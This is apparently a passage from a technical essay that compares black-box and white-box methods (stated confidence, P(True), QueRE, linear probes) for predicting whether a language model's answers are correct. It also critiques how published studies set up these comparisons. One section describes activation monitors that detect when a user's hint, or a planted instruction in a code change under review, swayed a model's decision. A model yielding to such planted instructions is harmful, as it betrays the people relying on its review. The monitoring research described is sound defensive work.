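The large fall in the AUROC of GPT-4.1's stated confidence comes mostly from a change in what counts as an error. GPT-4.1 got only 28 of the single-answer questions wrong, but it never asked for clarification, so all 539 ambiguous questions counted as errors and made up 95% of the errors in the combined set. The formula for pooled AUROC implies that its stated confidence ranked correct answers above answers to ambiguous questions only about 65% of the time. Its stated confidence still detected ordinary factual errors just as well as before.

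The prompt required a one-sentence reply and included the instruction "Provide only the answer", which probably made the five models less likely to ask for clarification. None did so more than 3.5% of the time. A system that lets its model ask questions would make fewer errors on underspecified questions. But systems that must answer everything will meet such questions in real use, and an AUROC from a carefully edited benchmark is likely to overstate how well a predictor works in those systems.

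## Comparing fairly with methods that read logits or activations

A comparison can be misleading if the predictors have different access to the target model, even when the questions and grader are the same. In some published results, a predictor that uses a few token probabilities does far better than one that uses thousands of activations. The activations can't have contained less information than the probabilities, so something else in the comparison must explain the result.

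### Why more access can't hurt in principle

A language model computes its token probabilities from its activations. Let *h* stand for all the activations on a given text and *o* = *g(h)* for the resulting probabilities. Any score *s(o)* based on the probabilities is also a score based on the activations, because it equals *s(g(h))*. The best possible AUROC from activations is therefore at least as high as the best possible AUROC from probabilities:

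$$\max_f \text{AUROC}\bigl(f(h)\bigr) \;\ge\; \max_s \text{AUROC}\bigl(s(o)\bigr).$$

Sampled answers and replies to follow-up questions don't give text-only users an advantage either, because anyone who has the weights can generate those too.

For P(True), even the simplest white-box method is enough. A *linear probe* multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. The model's own last step does almost the same thing. It takes the final activation vector *h* at the last position and multiplies it by a weight vector $w_v$ to get the logit of each token *v*. It follows that

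$$\ln \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})} = (w_{\text{Yes}} - w_{\text{No}}) \cdot h.$$

P(True) strictly increases with this quantity, so a linear probe with the weights $w_{\text{Yes}} - w_{\text{No}}$ would rank answers exactly as P(True) does, and setting those weights requires no graded answers. A probe trained on plenty of data should do at least as well. If a published probe does worse than P(True), it probably used activations from a different text or layer, was trained on too few answers, or was fitted poorly.

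### QueRE against a linear probe

Sam and colleagues compared QueRE, which scores an answer from the model's replies to about 50 follow-up questions, with two white-box baselines. One is a linear probe on the activations at the last token position. The other is a logistic regression on the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary. The table shows some of the AUROCs for LLaMA3 models. The fourth column is for a predictor that uses only the probability of "yes" to "Do you think your answer is correct?"

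| Dataset and model size | Linear probe | Whole vocabulary | One follow-up question | QueRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 8B | 0.652 | 0.563 | 0.850 | 0.948 |
| SQuAD, 3B | 0.703 | 0.689 | 0.922 | 0.958 |
| CommonsenseQA, 8B | 0.891 | 0.888 | 0.549 | 0.833 |
| HaluEval, 3B | 0.667 | 0.675 | 0.566 | 0.750 |
| DHate, 70B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.446 | 0.790 |

A single number, the probability of "yes" to one follow-up question, beat the probe in all six combinations of model size and open-ended dataset, with a margin of 0.2 on Natural Questions. If the probe had read the final activations after that same question, it could have matched this number with the fixed weights given above. Sam and colleagues call it remarkable that QueRE can often outperform white-box predictors, but its lead on these datasets reflects how this probe was set up more than what activations contain.

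The DHate result, by contrast, is oddly high. An AUROC of 1.0000 means that the probe put at most one pair in 20,000 in the wrong order. Unless something about the data made this easier, the probe would need to identify both the right label and the label the model chose for practically every comment. The target model may have made very few errors, or the test set may have contained near-copies of the training comments. Sam and colleagues don't discuss the result, and until someone explains it, it is poor evidence that probes are powerful.

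### Which text the probe read

The paper specifies the last token position but not the text, the layer or the length of the vector. The README of its code repository, *QueRE* by dsam99, names the script that extracts the features but omits these details too, so a reader would have to check the script for them.

The results may depend on whether a method is applied before or after the model answers. Suppose a model is asked when Australia became a federation and answers "On 1 January 1901". At the end of the question, the activations determine the next token, "On", which contains almost no information about the date the model will give. A follow-up question comes after the whole answer, so the model's reply can depend on the date. With multiple-choice questions this difference disappears, because the next token is the answer.

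A probe that read only the question should therefore do badly on open-ended questions and reasonably well on questions with fixed options. As expected, the probe had a lower AUROC than QueRE in all six open-ended comparisons for LLaMA3 models, but a higher one in nine of the 15 comparisons with fixed options. The probe probably did not read the open-ended answers it was supposed to judge.

If so, the grading may have widened the gap, since list matching can mark rambling answers wrong. A predictor that runs after the answer can detect rambling, but a probe on the question can only predict which questions will cause it.

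### Inputs, training answers and tuning

The regressions were also trained on the same number of answers but had very different numbers of inputs. LLaMA3-8B has 4,096 activations per layer at each position, LLaMA3-70B has 8,192, and both have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. If the probe used one layer, the number of inputs per training answer on Natural Questions was as follows:

| Predictor | LLaMA3-8B, 5,000 training answers | LLaMA3-70B, 1,000 training answers |
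|---|---|---|
| QueRE, about 50 inputs | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Linear probe | 0.8 | 8 |
| Whole vocabulary | 26 | 128 |

When a regression has more inputs than training answers, it can usually fit the training grades perfectly by using coincidences that don't recur in new answers. This may be why the 70B model's probe fell to chance (0.49 and 0.50) when Sam and colleagues trained it on one open-ended dataset and tested it on the other. But it can't be the main reason the figures were low to begin with, because on Natural Questions the probe did better on the 70B model (0.712) than on the 8B model (0.652), even though the 70B probe had ten times as many inputs per training answer.

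Sam and colleagues fitted every regression with scikit-learn's default settings, which can suit some sets of inputs better than others. The default adds a penalty of half the sum of the squared weights to the total log loss. A predictor that gave all 5,000 training answers a 50% chance of being correct would have a total loss of about 3,500. If a token's probability varies by only 0.001 between answers, the token needs a weight of 1,000 for this variation to change the log-odds by 1, and that weight adds a penalty of 500,000. The regression will therefore make almost no use of such tokens, however informative they are. QueRE's inputs are mostly probabilities of "yes" that can range from 0 to 1, so the penalty hardly affects them.

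The results on HaluEval also suggest a poor fit. For the 3B model, the probabilities of the two possible answers had an AUROC of 0.751, while the regression on the whole vocabulary had 0.675, even though its inputs should include those two probabilities. Adding the other 128,254 inputs seems to have made the predictor worse.

Sam and colleagues repeated the comparison with small, five-layer neural networks and found that QueRE still did well, but this did not solve the problem. Eight of the 28 white-box results with these networks are AUROCs of exactly 0.5, which almost always means that training failed and the predictor gave every answer the same score. On CommonsenseQA with LLaMA3-70B, a linear probe on the activations had an AUROC of 0.948, and a network had 0.5. Nobody would deploy that network, so it shouldn't count as a white-box baseline.

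### What "logits" means for OpenAI's models

Sam and colleagues also report a "logits" baseline for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, whose interface doesn't return full logits. The baseline uses a vector containing the five highest values that the interface returns and a zero for every other token. It therefore has the same log-probability access as QueRE, whose features also include the five highest probabilities in sorted order.

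On the datasets with fixed options, each method had the higher AUROC in five of ten comparisons. On BoolQ with GPT-3.5, for example, the top five values scored 0.824 and QueRE scored 0.821. The top five values come with the answer, while QueRE makes about 50 further calls, so these results favor the simpler method for multiple-choice questions. This may be because the long vector records which tokens were likely, and sorting the five values discards that information. On open-ended questions, QueRE was ahead in all four comparisons, by 0.06 to 0.12.

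### Whether a model is the best judge of its own answers

Even a well-fitted probe doesn't show whether the target model's activations contain information about correctness that another model couldn't infer from the text. Researchers call such information *privileged knowledge*. If there is little of it, people with text-only access can replace the missing activations with an open model that reads the target model's answers.

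*Generalized Correctness Models* reports fine-tuning two large open models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU exam questions. When the models saw the answers, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did. The paper attributes this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it scores 83.5% on MMLU and Llama scores 78.3%. Knowing the subject was evidently more useful for judging a finished answer than having written it.

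To remove this advantage, the paper repeated the test with only the questions. Llama then predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. The paper takes this as evidence that models have little privileged knowledge. But Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted "correct" would do about as well as either model. The two models could therefore reach similar accuracies without having learned anything about individual questions, or despite a real difference in how well they rank them. AUROC, which measures that ranking, would have been better for this comparison.

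The paper also shows how much graded answers from many models can help. Qwen3-8B trained on the graded answers of eight models had AUROCs of 0.890 for Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 0.865 for Gemma-3-27B's. Training on the target model's answers alone gave 0.857 and 0.811, and P(True) without training gave 0.807 and 0.707. These gaps don't measure privileged knowledge, because the eight-model version was trained on about eight times as many examples as the single-model version, and P(True) had no training. They do show that a small outside model trained on past graded answers can predict correctness better than asking the target model without training it.

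### Questions on which models disagree

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, April 2026) argued that earlier tests could have missed privileged knowledge because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In the paper's data, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. A probe on Gemma's activations can then predict Llama's success just by detecting whether Gemma will succeed.

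Their method has four steps:

1. A target model answers a set of questions, and a program grades the answers.
2. The target model and several other models each read the questions, and the researchers record their activations at the last token, at every fifth layer.
3. For each model, they train a linear probe to predict whether the *target* model answered correctly.
4. They compare the probe on the target model's own activations with the best probe on another model's, first on all questions and then only on those where the two models had different results.

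The probes are trained on all questions in both cases. If they were trained only on the disagreements, a probe could predict the target model's success by predicting the other model's failure.

The table shows the advantage in AUROC of the target model's own activations, averaged over layers.

| Target model | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
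| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 |

Across the full set of questions, only Gemma's own activations had an advantage. Gemma's activations were also usually the best at predicting the other models' success, so they may just represent question difficulty better. On the disagreements, every model's own activations did better, and all eight differences in those two columns were statistically significant. The test compares ten folds that share most of their training data, so it is somewhat lenient, but eight results in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance.

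In mathematics there was no such advantage. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the target model's own activations did 0.004 to 0.011 worse on the disagreements. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on factual questions depends on what a particular model has memorized, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem can be detected from any model's activations. Consistent with this explanation, the advantage on factual questions was near zero in the early layers and grew from about layer 10 to 15 onward, where earlier research has found that models retrieve facts.

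Ashuach and colleagues also give each difference as a percentage of the gap between the other model's probe and a perfect AUROC of 1. Gemma's advantage of 0.034 on TriviaQA is 6.8% of that gap, which puts the other probe at about 0.50 and Gemma's own at about 0.53. By the same calculation, the target models' own probes had AUROCs of about 0.49 to 0.57 on the disagreements in the table, little or no better than guessing. At the best layer instead of the average, Gemma's own probe reached about 0.56 and its advantage rose to 0.081.

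The choice of questions also favors the target model's own probe, because the subset includes only questions that one model answers correctly and the other answers incorrectly. If the other model's activations contain a signal of that model's own success, the signal points the wrong way for the target model on every one of these questions. Part of the target probe's advantage may therefore come from this signal making the other probe less accurate. That would still be evidence of privileged knowledge, but in the other model. The subset is therefore better for detecting such knowledge than for estimating how useful it is.

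In practice, a predictor has to rank all the answers. If a fifth of the questions are disagreements and the models are correct about equally often on both kinds of question, only about 4% of pairs consist of two disagreements. An advantage of 0.034 on those pairs adds about 0.001 to the overall AUROC.

A further test suggests that much of the signal in such probes comes from the question's topic. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its nouns and names, in the form "This text discusses [Concept A], [Concept B]", and trained probes on the target model's activations for this text. The probes kept about 75% of their above-chance AUROC on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and MATH, and 54% on Mintaka, a third factual dataset. They fell to chance on GSM1K, a set of school mathematics problems, presumably because nouns such as "savings account" don't indicate how hard a calculation is.

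All these probes used activations from the question, before the model answered, so they can't show how well activations taken after the answer predict whether it is correct.

### The original activations or only the original text

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, October 2026) separates the value of the original activations from the value of having the target model at all. It tests how outside pressure affects a model's decisions, not whether its answers are correct. In one task, a user hints at a preferred verdict on a moral dilemma, and the predictor must detect whether the hint changed the model's answer. In the other, the model reviews a proposed code change that contains a planted instruction to accept it.

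The predictors are small sets of trainable weights attached to the target model. They become active only after the original exchange has ended, so they can read the activations from that exchange but can't alter them. To check that this design can detect information found only in the activations, Oldfield and colleagues either added a random vector to the activations or subtracted it. The predictors learned to distinguish the two cases, although nothing in the text indicated which was which.

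They then trained separate predictors on the original exchange and on three altered copies, always to predict what had happened in the original:

- The *paraphrased* copy rewords the user's message.
- The *serialized* copy keeps every word but puts the whole exchange into a single message.
- The *system-prompted* copy keeps the words and the format but adds an instruction at the start.

The table gives average AUROCs over five runs. The first row uses only the difference between the logits of the two possible answers.

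| What the predictor read | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased copy | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Serialized copy | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| System-prompted copy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original activations consistently performed best, but they beat the strongest altered copy by at most 0.014. Rewording the text reduced performance much more, by 0.07 to 0.10. Comparing two predictors that read different texts can therefore easily produce a gap several times as large as the gain from using the original activations.

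Oldfield and colleagues found that the original activations helped notably more than average for exchanges in which a paraphrase would have changed the model's behavior. In such borderline cases, a copy of the exchange is a poorer guide to what the model did in the original.

All three copies ran through the target model itself, and the predictors read the resulting activations. Someone who has only the text of the exchange would have to run it through a different model, which this experiment didn't test, so the results don't show that a text-only user can do nearly as well as a white-box one. The logit difference, a single number from the original run, did better than the paraphrased copy on all four models, so even that one number would be valuable to users if a provider returned it.

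### Evidence from self-explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (February 2026) reported stronger evidence in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that models have information about themselves that others lack. They asked 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, to make decisions about short profiles and explain their decisions. One task was to predict whether a patient had heart disease. A second model then saw the profile and the decision and predicted what the first model would decide about a similar profile, once with the explanation and once without it.

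They measured the benefit as a share of the largest possible improvement in accuracy:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

NSG, or normalized simulatability gain, is the increase in accuracy divided by the largest increase possible. If explanations raised accuracy from 70% to 78%, NSG would be 0.08/0.30, or 27%. Over 7,000 pairs of profiles, it was between 11% and 37%, depending on the model. Explanations by other models that had made the same decision helped less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged access to how they make decisions. However, between 5% and 15% of the models' own explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong prediction.

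This result and the finding that Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did come from different tasks, so they need not conflict. Mayne and colleagues' predictors had to predict what a model would do, which depends entirely on the model. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the facts. A predictor that sees the answer mainly has to judge whether it is true, which gives a model with more factual knowledge the advantage. If the prediction is made before the answer, the predictor also has to anticipate what the target model will output, and information from inside that model could help.

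That would explain why Ashuach and colleagues found a small advantage on factual questions before the model answers. Activations might still be useful afterward, for example if they differ between a date the model remembered and one it made up. Nobody has run all these tests on the same models and questions, so this way of reconciling the results is only a hypothesis.

The explanations are also ordinary text, so users who see only the model's text can ask for one and give it, with any privileged information it contains, to a correctness predictor. Mayne and colleagues didn't test whether this improves the predictions.

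### Two questions that need different comparisons

Comparing predictors that have different levels of access to a model can help a user choose the best one for the access she has, or help a researcher find out whether extra access adds information about correctness.

A comparison meant to help a user choose a method should use each method at its best, even if the methods read different text. QueRE can use its 50 questions, and a probe can use whichever layer works best. Someone with white-box access can also compute all of QueRE's features, so the best white-box predictor is at least as good as QueRE and possibly better. In Sam and colleagues' experiments, QueRE beat two particular white-box baselines on open-ended questions, but this doesn't establish that a user with the weights should prefer QueRE to a good probe or to a combination of the two.

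For the researcher, the clearest design adds one kind of information at a time. It needs three predictors, trained on the same graded answers:

1. The first uses text-only scores, such as stated confidence and agreement among samples.
2. The second adds activations from a *different* model that reads the same question and answer.
3. The third adds the target model's own activations instead.

Suppose the AUROCs are 0.78, 0.84 and 0.85. A paper that reported only the first and third would credit white-box access with a gain of 0.07. But text-only users could get 0.06 of that gain by running an open model on the target model's text and using its activations, because the activations of any capable model summarize in detail what it has read. Only the remaining 0.01 would come from inside the target model.

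If the second and third predictors do equally well, the target model's activations may contain no extra information, or the predictor may be unable to extract it. A check like Oldfield and colleagues' added vector helps to distinguish these possibilities. If a predictor can't detect a signal that researchers put into the activations, its failure to find a natural one is only weak evidence that none exists.

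### Matching the conditions

All predictors in the second kind of comparison should read the same text up to the same point. If one uses the reply to a follow-up question, the probe should also have access to the activations after that question. The grades must also be the same for every predictor, and they shouldn't depend on features that only one predictor can detect, such as the length of the answer.

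A probe with 4,096 inputs may lose to QueRE when both are trained on 200 graded answers and win when both are trained on 5,000, so equal training data doesn't guarantee a fair test. Reporting AUROC at several training sizes would show whether which method does better depends on the amount of data. It would also help users, who rarely have thousands of graded answers.

Each method should get a similar amount of tuning, on data separate from the test set. Ashuach and colleagues put all activations on a common scale and chose between two penalties, 10 and 100 times as strong as the scikit-learn default that Sam and colleagues used. The choice of layer is part of the tuning. If seven layers were equally good and their AUROCs had independent sampling errors of 0.02, picking the best one on the test set would raise the reported figure by about 0.027 on average. Errors at different layers are correlated,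 so the real bias is smaller, but it could still exceed the differences these studies are designed to measure.

Comparisons should report the computation used per answer alongside AUROC. For someone who runs the target model, a probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations while answering. A probe applied after a follow-up question needs one more short pass through the model. QueRE needs about 50 such passes, and self-consistency needs several complete answers. A test with equal computation might therefore compare QueRE with a probe on the activations after the same 50 follow-up questions, or P(True) with a probe after one question.

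A comparison of two predictors should include a confidence interval for the difference between their AUROCs, computed on the same answers. In five of the 15 comparisons between QueRE and the linear probe on questions with fixed options, the AUROCs differed by less than 0.02. If a test set has 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers and the two AUROCs are near 0.6 with a correlation of 0.5, the difference has a standard error of about 0.018, so neither predictor is clearly better in those five comparisons.

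The AUROC gain from privileged knowledge may be too small for most test sets to detect. Suppose a target model's own activations raise AUROC from about 0.75 by 0.014, the largest gain in Oldfield and colleagues' study. If the two predictors' AUROCs have a correlation of 0.8, a researcher would need about 1,900 correct and 1,900 incorrect answers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. Sam and colleagues' test sets have 1,000 answers in total.
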